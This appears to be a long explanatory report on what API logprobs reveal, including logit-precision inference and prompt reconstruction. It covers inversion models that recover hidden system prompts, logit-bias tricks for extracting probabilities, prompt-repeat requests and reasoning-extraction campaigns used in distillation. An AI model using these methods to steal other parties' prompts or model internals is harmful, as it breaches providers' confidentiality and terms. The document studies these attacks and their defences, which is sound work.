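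BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so if the logits are in that format, the logit of the most likely token must be one of them. Subtracting the token's logprob from each possible value leaves at most 65,536 candidates for the constant. The attacker adds each candidate to the other 19 logprobs and discards it if any result is not a BF16 number. If at least one candidate remains, the logprobs are consistent with BF16 logits. This search takes milliseconds, while trying all four billion or so possible constants would take hours.

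A longer write-up of the method, *precision extraction*, works through an example in which a line break has a logprob of about −1.0124 and the word "I" has one of −2.3718. Adding 3.1374 gives 2.125 and 0.765625, which are both exact BF16 numbers. Adding a constant 0.001 larger would give 2.126 and 0.766625, which BF16 cannot represent exactly. The test allows an error of 0.00001 because the software's subtraction rounds slightly.

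The attacker tests the coarsest formats first, since finer formats can usually represent the same numbers. The chance that twenty BF16 logits would all fit an 8-bit format is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The method is less reliable for telling one 8-bit format from another. In tests with a small open model, it misidentified one 8-bit format as a coarser one on 11 percent of prompts, because a wrong constant happened to fit.

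Zhang and colleagues then sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten OpenAI and Google models:

| Format of the logits | Models | Prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | all 100 |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | all 100 |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98 |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97 |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the 32-bit ones. The method defaults to 32-bit when no coarser format fits, and any 32-bit calculation on the logits before the softmax, such as scaling them, would hide a coarser format. Google may therefore have used 16-bit logits in Gemini 2.0 and then processed them in a way that removed the pattern. Zhang and colleagues could not verify any of the results independently. The method identifies only the format of the logits, and a provider can store the weights or run other layers in different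 formats.

Customers would mainly use the method to notice if a provider silently switched to a cheaper, less precise setup. Providers lose little from the disclosure, and they can prevent it by adding a little random noise to the logprobs. The method should keep working on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as long as OpenAI offers them with 20 alternatives, but it can't work on Claude, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3, which return no logprobs. According to the write-up, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stopped exposing logprobs on their frontier models because of known vulnerabilities, though none of the three has publicly given that reason.

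Rounding can also reveal information when an API returns only text. In exact arithmetic, no number of biased requests would reveal the constant that separates logprobs from logits. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that real software can reveal it because it rounds numbers. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two.

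Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875, which give the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first logit and about 4.0000014 to the second, so the second token should win by about 0.0000014. With logits of 30 and 28, both sums are about 32, where the steps between representable numbers are large enough that rounding removes the difference and the tokens tie. With 29.875 and 27.875, the sums are just below 32, where the steps are half as large, and the second token still wins. If the software resolves ties in favour of the first token, the model outputs different tokens in the two cases.

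Chen and Gong can recover two positive logits exactly in at most 52 requests if they know the range of the logits. With a version that searches for the range, they succeeded on all 128 inputs to a small Qwen model in each of three programs for running open models. They did not test commercial APIs, where small variations between identical requests could hide the tiny differences the method relies on. A provider could prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before applying the bias.

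### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Companies that build applications on a language model often add secret instructions before the user's text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct these hidden prompts from the first model's next-token probabilities.

The researchers first checked whether a model's output probabilities retain information about earlier text. In each of 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's predictions later in the text with those for the original. The probabilities of likely tokens soon became almost the same again, but differences remained among the unlikely ones. Information about a prompt therefore remains in the probabilities of tokens that the model is unlikely to write next.

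Morris and colleagues assembled 2.33 million prompts and ran them through Llama-2 7B. They split each resulting list of 32,000 logprobs into 42 blocks. They then trained T5, a smaller model that turns one text into another, to take these blocks as input in place of words and output the original prompt.

On new prompts from the same collection, it recovered exactly 26.6 percent of those given to the base version of Llama-2 and 23.4 percent of those given to the chat version. Many other attempts were close. When the prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*, it produced a similar question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. A similar model given only Llama-2's written answers recovered no prompt exactly. Morris and colleagues also tried 20 handwritten requests designed to make Llama-2 repeat its prompt.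 The best one recovered 36.5 percent of prompts from the base version but none from the chat version, which had learned not to comply.

The method did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. For the chat version, it recovered 8.2 percent of a set of coding prompts and 6.6 percent of prompts from a collection of conversations about helpful and harmful requests. It also needed nearly the whole distribution, so a top-20 list is far too short. When Morris and colleagues hid everything except the most likely tokens, the reconstructions remained poor until they restored almost all the rest. An attacker can fill in the missing probabilities through logit bias, even when the API returns only text. Morris and colleagues conclude that the only foolproof protection is to return text alone and fix the temperature at zero, but the provider would also have to remove logit bias, because the binary search they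 describe works at a temperature of zero.

Building the reconstruction model for a commercial target would probably have been the most expensive step. At the 2024 estimate of $512 for 4,096 full outputs from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, 2.33 million outputs would cost about $290,000. Training on an open model and reusing the result is cheaper but less effective. When Morris and colleagues trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and reused the result on the 13-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 78 to 55, where 100 means the reconstruction contains exactly the right tokens.

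Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, greatly reduced the data needed for each prediction. A few thousand logprobs determine all the others, so they kept only about as many as the model has hidden dimensions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would be around 4,600 instead of 100,277. This let them use logprobs for many successive tokens of the answer, while Morris and colleagues had used only those for the first. The extra tokens help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt as they answer it. In one example, the hidden word "afraid" became recoverable when the model wrote "fear".

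For Llama 2 Chat, the share of prompts recovered exactly rose from 23 to 51 percent on the original collection and from 17 to 60 percent on the coding prompts. The newer Llama 3 was harder to invert, with 33 percent of prompts in the original collection recovered exactly. Results were much weaker for system messages, the hidden instructions an attacker would most want. On two sets of system messages, the reconstructions scored 38 and 34 for matching tokens, rising to 51 and 44 after further training on 50 examples from each set.

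Hiding logprobs does not fully protect a prompt either. When Nazir and colleagues applied their logprob method to a Mistral model without retraining, it scored 38 on the original collection, while an earlier method that uses only the written answers scored 61. The logprob method seems to learn features specific to one model that are of little use on another.

Some current APIs still allow an attacker to collect the necessary logprobs, because bias still affects which token the model writes. In the four-token example, "green" overtakes "blue" when its bias reaches 3. Subtracting 3 from the logprob of "blue", −0.440, gives −3.440 for "green". Finding this bias takes many requests per token, and the method works only if the API accepts logit bias and returns at least the top logprob. Someone who calls the API directly usually wrote the prompt and has nothing to steal. An attacker targeting another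 company's application would need it to let users set logit bias and see logprobs, which most applications have little reason to do.

Shorter lists can still reveal individual facts about an input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave images to three open models and asked questions such as "is there a blue sphere?" The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", mostly revealed properties that affected the answer, such as whether the image was blurred. With more logits, simple classifiers could also predict the sphere's size and material, and to some degree the properties of other objects. Identifying one of a few possible materials is much easier than reconstructing a whole prompt, which may explain why it takes less of the distribution.

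### Secrets for providers, evidence for customers

OpenAI treated the dimensions of its GPT-3.5 models as confidential and changed its API to make the last-layer attack harder. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should instead keep the signature as a feature, because customers who can check for unannounced changes have more reason to trust the company. They also thought a competitor would gain little from the hidden dimension, since it doesn't reveal the full last layer or improve the competitor's own model. Their method does make it cheaper to collect full outputs for copying a model or reconstructing prompts, but they considered serious extra harm unlikely because both threats were already known.

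The later work on prompts weakens that last point. Nazir and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 2024 paper, used the same property of the outputs to more than double the recovery rate. They concluded that providers would be unwise to rely on the cost of the attack to protect sensitive prompts. A provider that returned full logprobs to let customers verify the model would also give them everything the prompt-reconstruction method needs. The risk is smaller if only the person who wrote the prompt receives the logprobs.

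People also disagree about whether prompts should be secret. Morris and colleagues accept that prompts can contain private or commercially valuable information, but argue that hiding them makes language models harder to evaluate and regulate. A user who discovers that an application has instructions to favour certain products may see this as holding the company accountable, even though the company regards it as theft.

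The practical benefit to customers is also limited without the provider's cooperation. A customer can notice that a model's image has changed but can't tell from the change whether the model has become better or worse. The ellipse protocol requires the provider to hand over secret information, and Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that would compel providers to do so. Cryptographic proofs could give a stronger guarantee that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model, but each answer would take much more computation to generate.

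*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) suggests a compromise in which the API returns the order of the tokens but not their probabilities. A model can produce only some orders. In the four-token example, the logit of "clear" is always a weighted average of the other three, so "clear" can never come first or last, and only 12 of the 24 orders remain. A real model can produce such a tiny fraction of all orders that a single complete ranking almost certainly fits no other model.

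No fast general method is known for finding a last layer that could produce every ranking in a given set. This makes it very hard to forge a model's signature, although faking a single ranking may be easier. An attacker can still use a complete ranking to recover an approximate copy of the last layer, but Finlayson and colleagues found that a list can be short enough to prevent this and still long enough to identify the model.

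Such a list would be much longer than any OpenAI or Google has offered. In a test with Olmo 3 8B, distinguishing the base model from its instruction-trained version required the top 2,481 tokens, and the search took about half an hour with commercial software. The person checking also needs a copy of the last layer, which ordinary customers of a private model don't have. The method is better suited to checking weights that someone claims to have leaked from a company, because a few rankings from the company's API would show whether the weights are genuine.

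## Distillation: how far hiding probabilities protects a model from being copied

A company can copy much of what a model does without recovering any of its weights. It collects the model's answers and trains its own model on them. This is distillation, in which the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. The case for hiding logprobs as a defence has two premises and a conclusion:

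1. Probabilities teach a student more per request than text does.
2. Rival companies train their models on API outputs.
3. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes copying more expensive.

Experiments support the claim that token probabilities help one model learn from another, though the gain is moderate and more text can partly replace it. AI companies and US agencies have accused several Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. These accusations concern text, much of it from models that never returned logprobs, which weakens the case that hiding probabilities protects a model from being copied.

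### What a student learns from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They noticed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a much smaller chance of being a carrot. A student model trained on all the probabilities, which they called soft targets, learns which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

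"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes tests on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the correct labels made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the probabilities that the large one gave to each digit, it made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected its overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about the digit only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

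Those probabilities can be too small to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both models. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the four-token example change from 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 to 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. A customer who has all the logprobs can make this change without the provider's help by dividing each logprob by 2, converting the results to probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one.

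Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the student's predictions fit the target. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the student gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*, the loss with the full distribution is

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Suppose an untrained student gives "blue", "clear", "grey" and "green" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its loss is 1.089. The loss would reach its minimum of 0.948 only if the student matched the teacher's probabilities exactly.

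With a top-2 list, the simplest approach is to leave out the missing tokens:

$$L_{\text{top-2}} = -0.644 \log q_{\text{blue}} - 0.237 \log q_{\text{clear}}$$

This loss is lowest when the student gives "blue" 0.731, "clear" 0.269 and the other two tokens zero. The student therefore becomes more confident than its teacher. One remedy is to treat all the unlisted tokens as a single extra token with the remaining probability of 0.119.

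If the API returns only text and the teacher happens to write "clear", the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q_{\text{clear}}$$

or 1.204. The target is now a single token with a probability of one, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This example trains the student to make "blue" less likely, although the teacher considers "blue" more likely than the student does. Other draws correct the mistake. Averaged over many draws, the text loss is 1.089, the same as with the full distribution. Text sampled from the teacher at a temperature of 1 therefore leads the student towards the same probabilities, but with much more noise along the way.

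### How much the probabilities are worth in training

In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues at Samsung Research measured the difference by training students with 300 million parameters on ten billion tokens of web text. For each token, a teacher with three billion parameters supplied all, some or none of its probabilities.

A short list did more harm than good when the researchers simply left out the other tokens. The student's loss in predicting text was 2.96 with the top five, compared with 2.81 for a student that had no teacher at all. Lists had to contain about 50 tokens before they helped. The results improved when the researchers assigned the leftover probability to the token that actually came next in the text:

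| What the student received for each token | Loss (lower is better) | Score on language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.81 | 40.4 |
| Top 5, with the remainder assigned | 2.78 | 42.4 |
| Top 20, with the remainder assigned | 2.76 | 42.9 |
| About 12 different tokens, drawn at random | 2.75 | 43.0 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 42.1 |

The researchers calculated that the top 20 probabilities gave the student 73 percent of the improvement in loss available from the full distribution, and the top five gave it 44 percent. OpenAI and Google have both offered lists of 20. Shortening them to five would have made them less useful for distillation, but still useful. The test scores are less precise than the losses, since the student scored worse with the full distribution than with part of it, which is unlikely to reflect a real difference.

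The benefit also appeared with larger models. Anshumann and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to teach a student with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The student scored 57.5 when trained on the full distribution and 55.6 when trained on text only. After further training to follow instructions, the scores were 58.4 and 54.5.

More text can make up for missing probabilities, so a company with plenty of it loses less by going without logprobs. When the researchers trained the 300-million-parameter student on 100 billion tokens instead of ten billion, its score from text alone rose from 40.4 to 45.0, a bigger gain than any form of distillation had produced with ten billion. Using the full distribution still raised the score to 46.2, but the loss was 2.48 with or without it.

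These experiments do not reproduce the choice a company faces when it distils a model through an API. Their text-only student learned from ordinary web pages, but a company would train its student on answers written by the stronger model, which pass on some of that model's skill even without logprobs. The teacher also scored existing text, which requires prompt logprobs, and OpenAI has never offered those for its chat models.

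Prompt logprobs would also help with a method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities at each step. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) explains that this method corrects the student in situations it actually reaches, instead of only showing it how the teacher would have answered. A provider worried about distillation would therefore have a particular reason to withhold prompt logprobs, though OpenAI has not cited it.

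### When the two models divide words differently

The standard distillation losses assume that the teacher and student have the same vocabulary. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a study of training on a teacher's top-k logits, for example, defines both models' logits over one shared vocabulary. But when a company wants to improve an existing model with logprobs from someone else's API, the two models usually have different vocabularies.

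Suppose the teacher in the example has single tokens for "grey" and "green", but the student writes them as "gr" followed by "ey" or "een". The teacher's 0.087 for "grey" then has no matching entry in the student's first prediction. With the full distribution, the company can add the two words' probabilities to get 0.119 for "gr", then divide 0.087 by 0.119 to get 0.731 for "ey" after "gr". With a top-2 list of "blue" and "clear", it can do neither. In a real vocabulary, many tokens may begin with the same letters, and most of them will be missing from a top-20 list.

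A company training a new model could adopt the teacher's vocabulary if the provider has published it. If the two models' vocabularies differ, the teacher's logprobs are harder to use. The teacher's text works with either vocabulary, because the student can divide it into its own tokens.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the advantages of text distillation that the procedure is simple and works on any model behind an API. The main disadvantage it gives is the loss of "dark knowledge", a common name for the information in soft targets.

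### OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

OpenAI began to raise concerns about distillation privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of distillation in a letter to the US House committee on competition with China. OpenAI wrote that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions by routing requests through third parties. It also claimed to know that employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation", according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper The News.

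The quoted passages don't include the number of requests or distinguish between text and logprobs, both of which were available from some OpenAI models at the time. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Google and Anthropic publish figures

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts. The attackers tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users as a summary. They appeared to want the reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

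Google blamed researchers and private companies around the world for such attempts, without naming a country. In written testimony for a congressional hearing that April, Mahmood cited Google's report but went further than Google had, stating that all the major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese firms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which mostly targeted coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million, targeted similar skills as well as data analysis and images. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total.

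In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain step by step how it might have reached an answer it had already finished, which produced reasoning text for training. In others, DeepSeek asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could be used to train DeepSeek's own model. Logprobs could have made those grades more precise by showing how close Claude came to choosing a different grade. But Claude has never returned logprobs, and according to Anthropic, all three companies collected its outputs anyway.

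Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, payment patterns and other account records, which it did not publish. Other companies confirmed some of the attributions. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it used the same announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China. But it reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours, which would be hard to explain as ordinary use.

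### The US government's list of targets

The White House repeated the general accusation in an April 2026 memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that presidential adviser Michael Kratsios warned of foreign models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

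That September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a more specific account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic suspected. According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Their methods included persuading models to reveal their chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer.

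The models DeepSeek allegedly distilled included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which returned logprobs through at least some services in 2025, as well as GPT-5 and several versions of Claude, which did not. If the list is right, DeepSeek did not limit itself to models with logprobs. Moonshot's alleged targets included gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model whose logits are available to anyone who runs it.

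The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used these models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined separate campaigns.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless on 9 September, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a cheaper version of its own model. The dispute is about taking another company's outputs in breach of that company's terms.

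### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the campaign allegedly began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests that used one prompting technique, from more than 4,000 users. It later found similar prompts from over 15,000 users. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It tied a core group of these users to Moonshot but was not sure that all of them were working together.

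The users allegedly wrote prompts that made the model output normally hidden reasoning, so they again collected text. OpenAI did not claim that Moonshot had broken into its systems. There is some doubt about how much this reasoning helped Moonshot's Kimi K3, because Moonshot released that model on 16 July, about a week before the busiest days OpenAI described. Reasoning collected after the release could have helped only a later version.

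In October, unnamed sources claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had trained their latest models heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Neither company nor OpenAI had confirmed the claim, and the article notes that Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. If the sources are right, the two companies distilled a model that has never returned logprobs.

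### How much more expensive copying becomes

Hiding logprobs makes one kind of distillation far more expensive, because the customer has to make repeated requests to estimate the probabilities. In the Samsung experiment, the student learned from how often the teacher chose each token in random draws, and it did about as well as it did with the full distribution. A customer of a text-only API could gather the same information if the API lets them supply the beginning of an answer.

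To see 12 different tokens at one position, the customer must sample at least 12 times. A 500-token answer therefore takes at least 6,000 requests, each of which must include all the text so far. If that text averages 250 tokens, the model must process 1.5 million tokens to produce soft targets for one answer. With logprobs, a customer could get 20 alternatives at every position in a single request.

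But a company would be unlikely to spend its money that way. With 6,000 requests, it could collect complete answers to 6,000 different questions, including reasoning or code that the student could learn from directly. Hiding logprobs forces a distiller to use more text for the same result, but doesn't prevent distillation. The Samsung experiment suggests that the extra amount of text could be substantial for a small model.

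Views on the cost of distillation have also changed. In their 2024 blog post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that stealing or distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) assumes that anyone with API access can reproduce a substantial part of a leading model's abilities for a fraction of the original cost. It cites the routine training of smaller models on reasoning text from leading ones. That text can contain hundreds of intermediate steps, while logprobs only show how likely each token was.

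Logprobs may also be less useful for copying models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes its answer, it may assign nearly all the probability to one token at each step, in which case the soft targets add little to the text. The uncertainty that a student model could learn from lies mainly in the hidden reasoning, which logprobs for the visible answer do not cover.

Companies have put more effort into hiding that reasoning and detecting suspicious customers. Anthropic claims, according to IBTimes UK, that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. It also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. These are the company's own early estimates, but they suggest that a provider can obstruct distillation even if it has no logprobs to remove. The article's unnamed sources claimed that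 the restrictions had pushed distillers towards OpenAI.

### Whether distillation was the reason for hiding logprobs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not publicly linked any restriction on logprobs to distillation. The only reason Google gave was simplicity, which applied only to its newer interface, and OpenAI gave no reason for its rule on reasoning models. The best-documented motive for any restriction is preventing the attack on the last layer, but that explains only the changes of early 2024.

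The companies have been more open about distillation itself, but they do not discuss logprobs in those statements. Anthropic lists detection, stricter identity checks and sharing information with other companies, and says it is developing safeguards in its products, API and models. Removing logprobs could count as an API safeguard at another company, but Anthropic had none to remove. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that can make a student model worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI mainly recommend detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers and sharing information, none of which concerns token probabilities.

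OpenAI came closest to linking distillation with withheld logprobs when it cited distillation as a reason for discarding stored reasoning. One could reasonably infer that it withholds reasoning models' logprobs for the same reason. Outsiders have guessed at other motives, including concern about known vulnerabilities and the cost of sending full outputs.

The timing only partly supports the theory that companies restrict logprobs to prevent distillation. OpenAI was already complaining privately about DeepSeek when it released GPT-4.1 with logprobs in April 2025. It restored them with GPT-5.1 that November and still offered them with GPT-5.4, which it released weeks after its letter to Congress. A week after warning about distillation, Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro that at first returned logprobs on Vertex AI.

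Google then withdrew token probabilities within about six months, while several companies were reporting new distillation campaigns. It may have decided that even a small benefit to distillers was too much, but the dates would also fit a decision to drop a feature that few customers used.

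## Research methods that need the probability of a given text

Researchers often need the probability that a model assigns to a particular text, such as a sentence that a linguist has written with a deliberate error or a story that a psychologist's volunteers have already read. They can't make up for missing probabilities by collecting more text, as a company distilling a model can. With prompt logprobs, they could score either text in one request. OpenAI stopped returning prompt logprobs for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in October 2023 and has never offered them for its chat models.

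### Six uses of the same sum

If a text consists of the tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>* and follows a context *C*, its log-likelihood is the sum of its logprobs:

$$\log P(w \mid C) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid C, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each term is the logprob of the next token in the researcher's text, whatever the model would have written in its place. At least six research methods use this sum or its terms:

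| Method | What the researcher calculates |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | the answer with the highest log *P*(answer \| question) |
| Perplexity | *e* raised to the power of −log *P*(text) / *n* |
| Surprisal | −log *p*(word \| preceding text) |
| Minimal pair | whether log *P*(correct sentence) exceeds log *P*(incorrect sentence) |
| Test for training data | the average logprob of the text's least likely tokens |
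| Detection of machine-written text | log *P*(text) minus the average for slightly altered copies |

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the most familiar of these methods. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, free software used to test models in hundreds of papers, includes an example command for running the HellaSwag benchmark on OpenAI's davinci. HellaSwag gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible endings, which are scored by their likelihood. OpenAI also chose answers this way in its own evaluations of GPT-3, as Katz notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).

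One weakness of the method, which Katz also discusses, is that a model divides its probability among different ways of writing the same answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "PARIS" 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.35, a tester who scores only "Paris" and "Lyon" will record "Lyon" as the model's choice, although the two forms of "Paris" total 0.55.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a whole text. The four logprobs that text-davinci-003 returned for "Is this a bug?" add up to −10.256, an average of −2.564 per token, so the perplexity is about 13. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. If another model divided the same words into five tokens and gave them the same total logprob, its perplexity would be 7.8. Researchers who compare models with different vocabularies therefore divide by the number of words or bytes rather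 than tokens.

A document may be too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. According to the *LM Base Class* page of its documentation, lm-evaluation-harness splits such a document so that the model predicts every token exactly once. If the last piece is short, the harness adds earlier text in front of it, because a model with little context would predict the remaining tokens badly and raise the perplexity.

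Surprisal applies to single words. In the earlier example, "blue" has a surprisal of 0.440 after "The sky is", and "green" has 3.440. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have found that readers tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. According to Katz, surprisal also correlates with eye movements and with the N400, an electrical response in the brain, though researchers still debate how far this relationship holds. To test the relationship, they need the surprisal of the exact words their volunteers read.

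In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) took the same measurement from three OpenAI models, but to study the models rather than human readers. They recorded the logprob of the last word in 384 simple sentences, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". The sentences had been online since 2018 and the models might have seen them in training, so Hu and Levy added 222 items from news articles published in late March 2023, after the models' training data ended.

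A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". If a model gives the first a higher probability, researchers take this as evidence that it has learned the agreement rule. Comparing the two sentences largely cancels out the effects of sentence length and rare words, which would distort a single score. BLiMP, a widely used collection, has 67,000 such pairs, and Hu and Levy tested the OpenAI models on some of them.

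The method also works for knowledge of the physical world. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. "Leaves" is an unusual ending and "water" an impossible one, and a model may well write neither. A researcher can still learn something from which of the two the model assigns the higher probability.

Tests for whether a text was in a model's training data check whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. A text that the model has never seen usually contains a few words to which it assigns very low probabilities, while a memorised text contains fewer. The Min-K% Prob test therefore averages only the lowest logprobs. For "Is this a bug?", the lower half of the logprobs are −4.275 and −3.629, which average −3.952. The paper that introduced the test applied it to text-davinci-003 in 2023 and reported strong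 evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on copyrighted books. The evidence is statistical, because a conventional text can be predictable even if the model was not trained on it.

Detecting machine-written text relies on a similar comparison. A model tends to assign a higher probability to the sentences it writes than to close variants of them. Changing a few words usually lowers the log-likelihood of machine-written text sharply, while that of human writing falls less or rises. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, scores the original and many altered copies and compares the results. Its developers tested it on text from GPT-3, among other models. The detector needs a score for every copy, including those that no model wrote.

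### When the testing software refuses

The harness uses different types of request for these methods. One returns the log-likelihood of a supplied continuation, another scores a whole text for perplexity, and a third has the model generate text. The documentation advises test designers to use the log-likelihood request whenever possible.

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that develops the harness, lists the request types each commercial service supports. OpenAI's Completions API supports all three, but its Chat Completions API and Anthropic's models support only generation. The list marks both with "no logprobs". This is no longer literally true of OpenAI's chat models, many of which return logprobs for their own output, but the harness needs the logprobs of the prompt.

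lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend* states the restriction directly: log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks, such as the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, work only with completion endpoints. The restriction concerns the interface and not the type of model. If a host offers an instruction-trained model through a completion endpoint, the harness can put the question into the model's usual chat format and still score the answers.

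In a bug report titled *Loglikelihood is not supported* (issue 3275), the user arulp18 described trying to run three tests from the GLUE collection on an OpenAI chat model. The harness treats these tests as multiple choice by default, so it requested log-likelihoods and stopped with a "NotImplementedError". One of the tests, CoLA, asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. When arulp18 switched to generated answers, it returned a score of 0.0, which means that the answers have no relationship to the correct labels. An exact zero from a capable chat model more likely means that the software failed to read the answers than that the model could not recognize acceptable English.

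Many other benchmarks have the same requirement. NVIDIA lists ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA among the tasks that need an endpoint with both logprobs and echo. The tester also needs the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, to find where the question ends and the answer begins.

Testers can often rewrite a benchmark so that the model generates its answer, and for MMLU a single letter is enough. The test then works without token probabilities, but it also measures whether the model can understand the instructions and answer in the right format. Free text is also harder to score. Michaelov and colleagues point out that there are often many correct ways to phrase an answer. Exact matching misses some of them, and a second model used as a grader makes its own systematic errors. A score based on a closed model's generated answers is therefore hard to compare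 with a log-likelihood score for an open model.

### Why output logprobs and sampling do not fill the gap

If the model writes "The sky is blue", its top-20 lists give the probability of "grey" as an alternative to "blue", but not the probability of "today" after "The sky is grey", because the model never processed that text.

Submitting the sentence one token at a time rarely gives a probability for every token. Even if each token had a 95 percent chance of being among the top 20, the researcher would find all the tokens of a 20-token sentence only 36 percent of the time. Leaving out the sentences that fail would bias the results, because they contain the most surprising words, which a study of surprisal or training data most needs. A chat interface also presents the unfinished sentence as a message from a user, and the model usually replies to it instead of continuing it.

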